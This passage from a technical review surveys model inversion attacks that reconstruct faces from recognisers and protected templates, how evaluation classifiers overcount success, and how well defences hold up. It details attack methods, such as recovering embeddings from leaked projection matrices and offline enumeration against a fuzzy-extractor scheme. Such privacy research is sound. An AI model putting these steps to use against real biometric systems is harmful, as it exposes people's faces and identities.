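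Against three schemes that transform the embedding itself, the average attack success rate was about 20% for PolyProtect, 28% for SlerpFace and 66% for MLP-Hash. The MLP-Hash result is weak evidence of how a real service would fare, because the researchers used one random seed for everybody, while the scheme is meant to give each user a different one. With a shared seed, the protected embeddings are all scrambled in the same way, and a mapping network can learn to unscramble them.

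### PIPE and protected templates

A service can store a hash of a password instead of the password, but an ordinary hash does not work for faces. Two photographs of the same person give slightly different embeddings, and the hashes of those embeddings would be unrelated. Template protection schemes try to keep the embedding secret while tolerating such differences. Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion Attacks Meet Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, attacked two of these schemes with a method called PIPE.

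PIPE assumes that everything the service stores has leaked, including each user's random seed. The attacker also knows the protection algorithm, can query the protected model, and has public face images of other people. PIPE first recovers a surrogate embedding x* from the leaked data, then generates a face with a diffusion model conditioned on x*. Training the diffusion model on CelebA took about 10 hours.

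The first scheme, Facial-FE, rounds the embedding x to a nearby lattice point c and stores the difference c − x, so that the service can correct small errors later. To work accurately, it must first shrink the embeddings so much that more than 194 of the 512 coordinates of c are zero. At those coordinates, the stored difference is the embedding's value with its sign reversed. PIPE uses the stored difference directly as x*.

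The other scheme, multispace random projection, multiplies the embedding by a random matrix R and keeps 128 numbers in place of 512. The service needs R to check new photographs, so it stores R as well. PIPE multiplies the leaked template by the pseudo-inverse of R:

y = Rx / √n, x* ∝ R⁺y

Here n is 128, R⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, and x* is the part of x that lies in the 128-dimensional subspace spanned by the rows of R. For a random subspace, x* keeps on average a quarter of the squared length of x, so its cosine similarity with the true embedding is about 0.5. The calculation also puts all users back into the same coordinates, whatever their seeds, so one diffusion model works for everyone.

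The table gives the share of reconstructions that the attacked recogniser matched to the original photograph. Guessing succeeds about 1% of the time with FaceNet and between 1% and 8% with ArcFace.

| Protection | Recogniser | CelebA | LFW | CASIA-WebFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial-FE | FaceNet | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Facial-FE | ArcFace | 95.8% | 96.2% | 89.0% |
| Random projection | FaceNet | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
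| Random projection | ArcFace | 64.1% | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| Random projection, secret seed | FaceNet | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Random projection, secret seed | ArcFace | 7.0% | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Random projection protects embeddings only while the seed stays secret, and an attacker who copies the whole database also gets the seed. The match threshold is lenient, at a cosine similarity of about 0.39, and the ArcFace version accepts 7.4% of strangers as matches. No independent recogniser judged the generated faces, so the figures are not comparable with those for FEM.

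The results also suggest that the information PIPE uses to reconstruct a face comes from the leaked vector rather than from the recogniser's training data. This ArcFace model was trained on CASIA-WebFace, yet PIPE did worst against ArcFace on that dataset, so the people in the training data were no easier to reconstruct than others. This evidence is not conclusive, because image quality differs between the datasets.

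The diffusion model's contribution is less clear. On unprotected FaceNet embeddings, PIPE succeeded 99.8% of the time and Bob, an older convolutional inverter, 99.4%, though PIPE's images were much more realistic, with an FID of 19 against 58. Bob's success rate fell to 0.2% against random projection, but it appears to have received the protected embeddings without the pseudo-inverse step. Its gap with PIPE there probably reflects the missing recovery of x* rather than the lack of a diffusion model.

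Prabhakar and colleagues also ran GMI and KED-MI on the recogniser after adding a classification layer to it, and both succeeded less than 0.2% of the time. They attribute this to the limited information in classifier outputs, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because both attacks reach far higher accuracy on ordinary CelebA classifiers. The adaptation to the recogniser may have failed.

#### A replacement scheme

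Prabhakar and colleagues propose a scheme called L2FE-Hash. For each user, the service draws a random matrix A and a random secret b, and stores A, the sum Ab + x, and a hash of b. The embedding x acts as noise that hides b. When the user returns with a new embedding x′, the service subtracts it from the sum, which leaves Ab plus a small error. It corrects the error to recover b, then checks b's hash against the stored one. Against this scheme, PIPE succeeded no more often than guessing. Its images still had an FID of about 20, so it produced realistic faces of the wrong people.

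The protection made recognition much less accurate. In tests with 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs, the scheme accepted 65% of genuine users and 4% of strangers with FaceNet, and 60% of genuine users and 26% of strangers with ArcFace. Without protection, the rates were 89.5% and 0.8% for FaceNet, and 79.3% and 7.4% for ArcFace.

The false matches also make the template easier to recover. Someone with the stolen record can run the check offline on strangers' faces. Any face the scheme accepts yields the correct b, and subtracting Ab from the stored sum then gives x. This takes about four attempts on average if 26% of strangers pass, and about 25 if 4% pass. An appendix to the paper describes this kind of enumeration as a way to estimate how unpredictable the stored values are. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several photographs to improve accuracy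 at login, but this would not stop an offline attacker, who needs only one match.

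## What a realistic reconstruction proves about leakage

The PIPE attack produced realistic faces even against the L2FE-Hash scheme, where it found the right person no more often than guessing. A diffusion model trained on faces turns almost any input into a convincing face, so realism is not evidence that the attacked model leaked anything. The evidence has to come from the reconstruction's likeness to the target person, which is usually measured by attack accuracy when the attacked model is a classifier.

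### Wrong faces that the evaluation classifier accepts

In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluation classifiers reject bad reconstructions, as reliable ones would. They ran PPA against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub and PLG-MI against a VGG16 trained on CelebA, then picked out the reconstructions that did not show the target person. Inception-v3, the standard evaluation classifier for PPA, assigned 89.04% of the failed PPA images to the target label. A FaceNet classifier did the same with 97.55% of the failed PLG-MI images.

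These classifiers rarely match an arbitrary face to a given private label. Ho and colleagues also paired the same number of real FFHQ portraits with random private labels. Inception-v3 predicted the random label for 0.94% of them, and FaceNet for none.

The explanation they offer comes from research on adversarial examples. In the familiar kind, called Type II, someone changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier's answer changes. In a Type I example the image changes so much that a person would no longer give it the same label, but the classifier's answer stays the same. Let T be the target model, x a private photograph of the person and x_r the reconstruction. A failed reconstruction that T accepts satisfies

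T(x_r) = T(x) = y

although an ideal judge would see two different people. This is also the definition of a Type I example. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others that learned the same task from the same data, and the evaluation classifier shares both with the target model.

The definitions match exactly, but this proves little because any misclassified image satisfies them. The gap between 89% and 1% is stronger evidence, though ordinary resemblance could explain part of it. A random FFHQ face has no particular resemblance to the target person, whereas a failed reconstruction often has the right hair colour, age or jaw, because the attack searched for whatever raised the label's score. An evaluation classifier with 530 labels and no "none of these" option must assign such a lookalike to one of them, which may be the target's. A fairer control would use photos of real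 strangers whom the target model confidently mistakes for the person, like the public images that PLG-MI selects for each pseudo-label. Under either explanation, attack accuracy counts faces that do not show the person as successes.

### A judge from outside the task

Ho and colleagues replace the evaluation classifier with a multimodal language model, which takes both images and text and was never trained to tell the private people apart. In each query, they show the model a reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target person and ask whether it shows the same person, allowing for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. The model must answer yes or no.

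Ho and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.0 after testing three models on real FaceScrub photographs. Gemini returned yes for 93.84% of same-person queries and 4.41% of different-person queries. ChatGPT-5 refused more than three quarters of the queries, but it performed about as well as Gemini once they removed the wording about identity.

Reconstructions are harder to judge than photographs. Four people rated each of 300 reconstructions from five attacks, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three raters agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people accepted and 22.88% of those that people rejected, which implies that people accepted 62 of the 215 images and Gemini 94. Because Gemini is more lenient than human raters, success rates based on its judgments are probably too high on average.

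The table shows some of the 27 setups that Ho and colleagues rescored. IF-GMI is the attack that also optimises features inside the generator, and MetFaces is a collection of faces from works of art. The last column is the share of Gemini-rejected images that the evaluation classifier accepted.

| Attack | Private data | Prior's data | Classifier's accuracy | Gemini's accuracy | False positives |
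|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% | 94.60% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% | 72.21% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% | 99.49% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% | 88.49% |
| KED-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 73.13% | 69.53% | 69.80% |
| PPA | Stanford Dogs | AFHQ (animals) | 81.98% | 74.58% | 61.07% |

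No setup reached 80% accuracy when Gemini judged the images, although several exceeded 90% when the classifier did. For KED-MI, the two accuracies nearly agree, but the judgments of individual images are almost unrelated. The classifier accepted 74.59% of the images that Gemini accepted and 69.80% of those that Gemini rejected.

In the first row, the classifier accepted 94.58% of the good reconstructions and 90.09% of the bad ones. Before looking at the classifier's verdict, the chance that an image shows the right person is 28.4%. By Bayes' rule, a positive verdict raises it to

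0.2837 × 0.9458 / 0.9139 ≈ 29.4%

so the classifier's approval adds about one percentage point.

Accuracy measured by a classifier can also rank target models wrongly. PPA's accuracy against MaxViT, a newer type of network, was 11.91 points lower than against ResNet-18 when measured by the classifier, but 1.82 points higher when measured by Gemini.

Gemini's errors vary between setups, so no single correction would fix its numbers. It accepted only 1.56% of the images from the MetFaces prior, far below the 22.88% error rate on the human-rated sample. The classifier's measured error also depends on whether humans or Gemini set the standard. In a separate comparison against human judgement, the classifier's false-positive rate was 43.70% and Gemini's was 15.13%. With Gemini as the standard, the classifier's rate was above 70% in 16 of the 27 setups. The direction of the classifier's error is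 well supported, but figures such as 99% depend on one language model's judgements of small, synthetic faces.

Smith and colleagues compared an ordinary evaluation classifier with a robust one, which relies more on features people can see because it was trained on adversarial images. For an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, attack accuracy was 82.3% according to the ordinary evaluator and 46.3% according to the robust one. On CelebA the two nearly agreed, at 45.9% and 51.8%. When the target model had itself undergone strong adversarial training, the ordinary evaluator gave 43.0% on FaceScrub and the robust one gave 90.1%. The choice of evaluator can change the score more than the choice of attack.

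### What follows for diffusion-based attacks

None of the 27 setups uses a diffusion prior. KED-MI, PLG-MI, PPA, IF-GMI and LOMMA (which combines a new loss with augmented models) all search a GAN. The accuracies published for Unstoppable Attack and Diff-MI come from the same kind of evaluation classifier, so they have the same weakness, but the size of the error may differ.

Diff-MI is the more prone of the two to false positives, because its tuning, image optimisation and final PGD step all follow the target model's gradients. In the Diff-MI user study, the tuning stage raised attack accuracy but did not make the faces look more like the target people, as one would expect if many of the added successes were false positives.

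Unstoppable Attack never optimises an image against the target model, so it has less opportunity to build an adversarial pattern. But it trains on images of strangers that the target model mislabelled, and its final filter keeps the images that the target model labels most consistently. Both steps favour lookalikes, which an evaluation classifier with no "none of these" option will tend to accept. Working from labels alone does not prevent these false acceptances. Ho and colleagues also rescored BREP-MI, a label-only attack that uses a GAN, and the classifier accepted 79.01% of the images that Gemini rejected.

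KNN distance and FID do not solve this problem with attack accuracy, because KNN distance relies on the same evaluation classifier and FID ignores identity. Sharp portraits of the wrong people could score well on all three measures. This is more of a concern with diffusion models, because a wrong face is harder to notice when it is convincing than when it is smeared.

Attacks on embeddings give stronger evidence of leakage when researchers judge the reconstructions with separate recognisers, as in the tests of FEM, because a recogniser with a match threshold can reject a face.

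Rescoring the diffusion attacks would be cheap. Ho and colleagues paid about $0.0003 per query, so judging the 1,500 reconstructions that Diff-MI made for one target model would cost less than 50 cents. People would still need to rate a sample, because Gemini often accepts faces that people reject.

### How much of the face comes from the prior

Even a reconstruction that shows the right person contains many details that did not come from the target model. If the target model gives no information about x, then by Bayes' rule the posterior p(x | y) equals the prior p(x), and the attack returns a random face like those in the public training data. If the model gives a little information, the attack returns a face with a few correct details and the rest filled in from the prior, all equally sharp.

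Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, measured this transition while controlling the amount of information exactly. Their attacker extracts a noisy copy of one training image from training gradients, rather than inverting a classifier. The defender has added Gaussian noise to these gradients, as differential privacy requires. A diffusion model then denoises this copy, starting from the step with the same noise level.

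The researchers varied the signal-to-noise ratio, μ, and tested 5,000 images from each of three datasets. At high μ, the reconstruction closely matched the original. From about μ = 20 downward, it began to deviate but kept general attributes such as gender or overall colour. At about μ = 5 and below, the diffusion model still produced a plausible image, but it was no more similar to the original than two unrelated test images were to each other.

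Performance also depended on the prior's training data. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did worse on celebrity portraits, and worse still on chest X-rays, than a model does on images like its training data. The prior's training data also affects attacks on classifiers, as Peng and colleagues showed for GAN priors, and the effect can be large. The two rescored IF-GMI setups in the table above use the same attack and the same target architecture and training data, but the success rate as judged by Gemini is 34.46% with a prior trained on photographs and 1.56% with one trained on works of art. Attack accuracy therefore reflects both the target model and the attacker's prior, so a low score may mean only that the prior was poor.

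#### Generating without the target model

The simplest control is to sample faces from the prior alone and score them. GMI and DiffUMI both include this control, and the scores were close to zero, so not just any good face would pass. The control is weak, though, because a random face has little chance of matching one particular person among hundreds.

A stricter control runs the identical attack on a second target model, trained without the person's photographs and with their label given to somebody else. The researcher then compares both sets of results with the original person. If the first model's results resemble that person more closely, the difference must come from their photographs.

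*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, makes this kind of comparison with a diffusion model as the target of the attack. They hid the left half of each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, had a model fill it in 5,000 times, and kept the ten results that a membership test scored highest. The filled-in halves were much closer to the originals when the model had trained on the image than when it had not. Without results from a model that had not trained on the image, they could not have told whether a good guess came from memorizing the image or from learning what birds and cats generally look like.

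#### The nearest public image

A diffusion model can also reproduce its own training images. If it returns a near copy of a public photograph, the face is real and sharp but isn't that of the person the attack is trying to reconstruct. The target model has then affected only which public image was returned. With 30,000 public images, that choice carries at most about 15 bits of information.

Carlini and colleagues generated about a million images from each of several published CIFAR-10 models and counted near copies of training images. Two diffusion models yielded 301 and 232. StyleGAN-ADA, a GAN with about the same FID as the better of the two, yielded 150, and four weaker GANs yielded between 49 and 95. *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a study in which GANs trained on faces occasionally replicated training images. GANs therefore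 copy training images too, and replacing one with a diffusion model seems to increase the copying by a moderate factor.

Membership inference results are less consistent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Carlini and colleagues identified 50% of the diffusion model's training images and under 30% of the GANs'. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was almost the same, at 0.74 for the GAN and 0.75 for the diffusion model. The gap was larger when both were trained with differential privacy, at 0.53 and 0.60 for the weakest privacy setting. An attacker has no reason to train the prior with differential privacy, so the comparison with ordinary training is the relevant one here.

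Whether a prior copies its training images also depends on how long it trains. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale CelebA faces. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces they used. Copying began after roughly 300 steps for every face in the training set, and doubling the width of the network halved that time. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This ratio avoids false alarms from bland images that lie fairly close to every training image.

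By that rule of thumb, a prior trained on 30,000 public faces would start copying after about nine million steps on the mid-sized network, and sooner on a larger one. Copying should be rare if the attacker stops training once the images look good. Training on pseudo-labels is riskier because each private label may have only a few dozen or a few hundred public images. *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* also cites evidence that a diffusion model can memorise some classes and generalise on others. Labels with few public images are the ones to check for copying. A face recogniser is better for this than pixel distance because it can still match the public person when the background has changed.

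*MGE* extracts a diffusion model's training images by guiding the model with a membership classifier, and recovers hundreds of them within about 131,000 attempts. Some of its outputs satisfy the classifier, but their poor detail shows that they are not training images. False positives therefore also appear when a diffusion model follows the gradient of a classifier derived from its own noise predictions. To reduce them, *MGE* averages the guidance over randomly recoloured, resized, shifted and partly masked versions of each image, much as PPA averages its scores over random crops.

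#### Shared identities

If the same person appears in the private data and in the prior's training data, the face may come from the prior and only the name from the target model. Researchers can remove such people, as Unstoppable Attack did in its tests, or show that they are too few to affect the result, as DiffUMI did with its overlap check. Neither is practical for a prior trained on billions of web images. Researchers could instead report success separately for people in the private data who are unlikely to be on the web, but the standard benchmarks consist of celebrities.

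#### Several draws for one label

An attacker, or an auditor without the private photographs, has no original to compare a reconstruction with. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest generating several reconstructions and looking for what stays constant. They made five from each noisy image and found that the average similarity among the five was close to their similarity to the hidden original. Hair colour stayed the same across reconstructions down to about μ = 20, and gender down to about μ = 5.

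The same idea can be applied to class labels. Let a be some measurable attribute of a reconstructed face, such as hair brightness. Over many labels and many draws, its variance splits into two parts:

Var(a) = E[Var(a | y)] + Var(E[a | y])

An attribute such as hair colour can vary among faces drawn for the same label and between labels. The prior produces the first kind of variation, while the second must come from the target model or from the way the attacker used it. If the variation between labels is near zero, the label has almost no effect on the attribute. If it is large, the auditor still has to check that the label's average is right for the person, because a target model could consistently associate someone with the wrong hair colour.

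Strong guidance makes this test less reliable because it reduces variation within a label. Optimising an image instead of sampling it, as Diff-MI does, has the same effect. The first part of the variance then shrinks even though no more information has leaked, and invented details look as stable as real ones. The test is most informative with plain conditional sampling (w = 0). Even then, it cannot detect features that the prior gives to everyone, such as studio lighting in a collection of celebrity portraits.

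### What in the target model leaks

Most defences rest on the idea that a classifier leaks because its internal features depend too much on its training images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, by Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), argues against this idea with three experiments, all using high-resolution images and GAN-based attacks.

The researchers measured dependence at four layers with HSIC, the statistic that the defence BiDO penalises during training. HSIC was between 71.7 and 72.7 in an undefended ResNet-152 and between 73.6 and 73.7 in the model with BiDO, so the defence had not lowered it. When they changed BiDO's settings so that HSIC fell below 10 at three of the four layers, the PPA attack's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.5%, so lower dependence, at least by this statistic, did not bring more privacy.

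In another test, they shuffled the training labels. A network can only learn shuffled labels by memorising each image, and theirs classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but almost no new ones. PPA failed against this network. The distance between reconstructions and private images, measured in the features of a separate face recogniser, rose from 0.77 with true labels to 1.25 with shuffled ones.

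This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, after shuffling, each label covers photographs of many different people and so has no typical face for the attack to recover. The experiment shows that an attack that looks for the common features of a class does not recover memorised images. An attack that looks for individual images, such as membership inference, might still succeed against the same model.

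In the remaining experiment, the researchers deleted about 97.8% of the pixels in every FaceScrub training image before training, and the resulting ResNet-152 still recognised 91.0% of test photographs. PPA reached 59.2% accuracy against it, compared with 63.4% against an undefended model trained on whole images and stopped early so that its test accuracy was similar. By the distance measure, the reconstructions from the model trained on incomplete images were slightly closer to the private images than those from the undefended model.

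Part of the explanation is that people can recognise a face from few pixels. If the images are 224 × 224, the remaining 2.2% is about 1,100 pixels, as many as in a 33 × 33 thumbnail, and people can often recognise a familiar face at that size. The target model supplies roughly that much information, and the GAN fills in skin, hair and background from public faces. A detailed reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the model received the details. Some theoretical guarantees cover the deleted pixels completely, but they apply to unbiased estimators, and an attacker with an image prior deliberately biases the reconstruction toward plausible faces.

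#### Features that people cannot see

Torp and colleagues propose that leakage depends on which features the classifier uses. Researchers who study adversarial examples distinguish robust features, such as the shape of a nose, from non-robust ones. Non-robust features are faint patterns that people cannot perceive and tiny changes can reverse, but that still predict the label on new images. A classifier that relies on them can recognise a person accurately while giving an attacker little that looks like that person.

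The study measured each model's reliance on non-robust features by how much accuracy it lost when its test images were altered slightly. The undefended ResNet-152 still recognised 89.9% of the images when each pixel changed by at most 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. A model with the defence TL-DMI recognised 91.1% of unaltered images but none of the altered ones. Across 18 models, a regression on ordinary accuracy and accuracy under three sizes of change explained about 93% to 95% of the variation in the success of the PPA attack. A fit this close is easier to get with only 18 models and four predictors than with a larger sample.

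To test the cause directly, they designed a training method that encourages non-robust features. Ordinary adversarial training takes an image of one person, alters it slightly so that the network sees a second person, and teaches the network to keep answering with the first. Anti-adversarial training teaches the network to answer with the second, so that it learns the faint pattern and ignores the visible face. The loss combines this with ordinary training:

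L(x, y) + λ · L(x + δ, y′)

where δ is the small alteration toward another label y′, and λ sets its weight. The researchers trained ten networks and assigned half of them at random to λ = 0. PPA's accuracy was 84% against those and 6.5% against the rest. This is good evidence that non-robust features can protect a classifier. It does not prove that earlier defences work for the same reason, for which the evidence is the regression.

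### How the defences hold up

The claim about non-robust features covers three of the defences in these tests, all of which aim to reduce the dependence between images and features. MID penalises the mutual information between the model's inputs and outputs, BiDO penalises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), and TL-DMI trains only the later layers on private data and takes the earlier ones unchanged from a public model.

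Other defences weaken the gradients that an attack follows, and Torp and colleagues treat these separately. Negative label smoothing trains the model toward targets slightly above 1 for the correct label and slightly below 0 for all others. RoLSS removes some of the network's skip connections, which carry signals past layers.

Smith, Torp and Breuer followed up in October 2026, asking whether the gradient-weakening defences remove information or only make it harder to find. They changed two settings of PPA and left its GAN alone. One change raised the learning rate tenfold. The other replaced PPA's Poincaré loss with cross-entropy, either in its ordinary form or with negative smoothing. For C labels and a smoothing value of −0.05, the gradient with respect to the target label's logit is

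p(y | x) − (1.05 − 0.05/C)

As the target model becomes certain, this gradient approaches about −0.05, instead of zero as with ordinary cross-entropy, so the search keeps moving.

The table shows PPA's accuracy against ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. The July and October studies report somewhat different results for the same defences. The last column gives the strongest result from any version of the attack in the October study.

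| Defence | Test accuracy, July | PPA, July | PPA, October | Strongest PPA, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 90.6% | 16.0% | 10.5% | 69.2% |

Negative label smoothing looked like the best defence in July and lost most of its advantage in October. Its gradients already traced the eyes, nose and mouth under the standard attack, so they contained information that the attack's search was not using. The increase in attack success is probably not all false positives, because the distance to private images in a separate recogniser's features also fell, from 1.217 to 0.796. That distance was 0.806 for an undefended model under the standard attack. Only anti-adversarial training kept its protection on FaceScrub,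 where no version of the attack exceeded 5.8% against it.

The October results also extend the link between privacy and robustness. Smith and colleagues fitted the regression on the undefended models and the three original defences, then used it to predict leakage from models with other defences or training methods. It explained about 60% of the variation under the standard attack and evaluator, and 74% under the adapted attacks and robust evaluator. Gradient-weakening defences, which the July paper had treated as exceptions, fit the pattern better once the attack could get past them. The adapted attacks are only three settings of one method, so even the last column is a lower limit on what these models leak.

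A defence can also lower measured attack accuracy by removing false positives. Ho and colleagues rescored PPA against defended ResNet-101 models. TL-DMI reduced attack accuracy from 84.69% to 34.17% under the evaluation classifier, but only from 28.68% to 25.09% under Gemini. Most of its apparent benefit came from reducing matches that Gemini had not confirmed even without the defence. Negative label smoothing still helped under Gemini, with attack accuracy at 10.54%, though this was before anyone adapted the attack to the defence.

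Ho and colleagues attribute false positives to adversarial features that the target model and the evaluator share. This is hard to reconcile with Torp and colleagues' argument that a GAN-based attack can extract little from a model that relies on invisible features, which suggests that a GAN cannot easily generate those features. If so, the false positives probably come more from partial visible resemblance, such as the right hair on the wrong face. Using Gemini and human raters to rescore the models from anti-adversarial training would help to decide between the two explanations.

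#### The same defences and diffusion priors

Li and colleagues tested one defence from the table, BiDO, against Diff-MI, and the attack's accuracy fell by about 12 points. Other tests of diffusion-based attacks cover protected face recognisers and split inference, which use different defences. The figures above for MID, TL-DMI, negative label smoothing and anti-adversarial training come from attacks with GAN priors, and there are reasons to expect some of them to change with diffusion priors.

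A search through a GAN can follow only the parts of the target model's gradient that correspond to images the generator can produce. Diff-MI updates pixels directly and relies on the prior loss to pull the image back toward plausible faces, so faint patterns may remain in its output. If the target model relies on such patterns, Diff-MI might raise that model's confidence without making the image look more like the person, and an evaluation classifier's score could wrongly indicate leakage.

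Unstoppable Attack uses no gradients, so defences that only weaken gradients should do little to stop it. Anti-adversarial training might still work, because it changes how the target model labels public faces. If the model groups those faces by patterns that people cannot see, the faces under one label will have little visible in common, and a diffusion model trained on them will not learn to generate a particular person.
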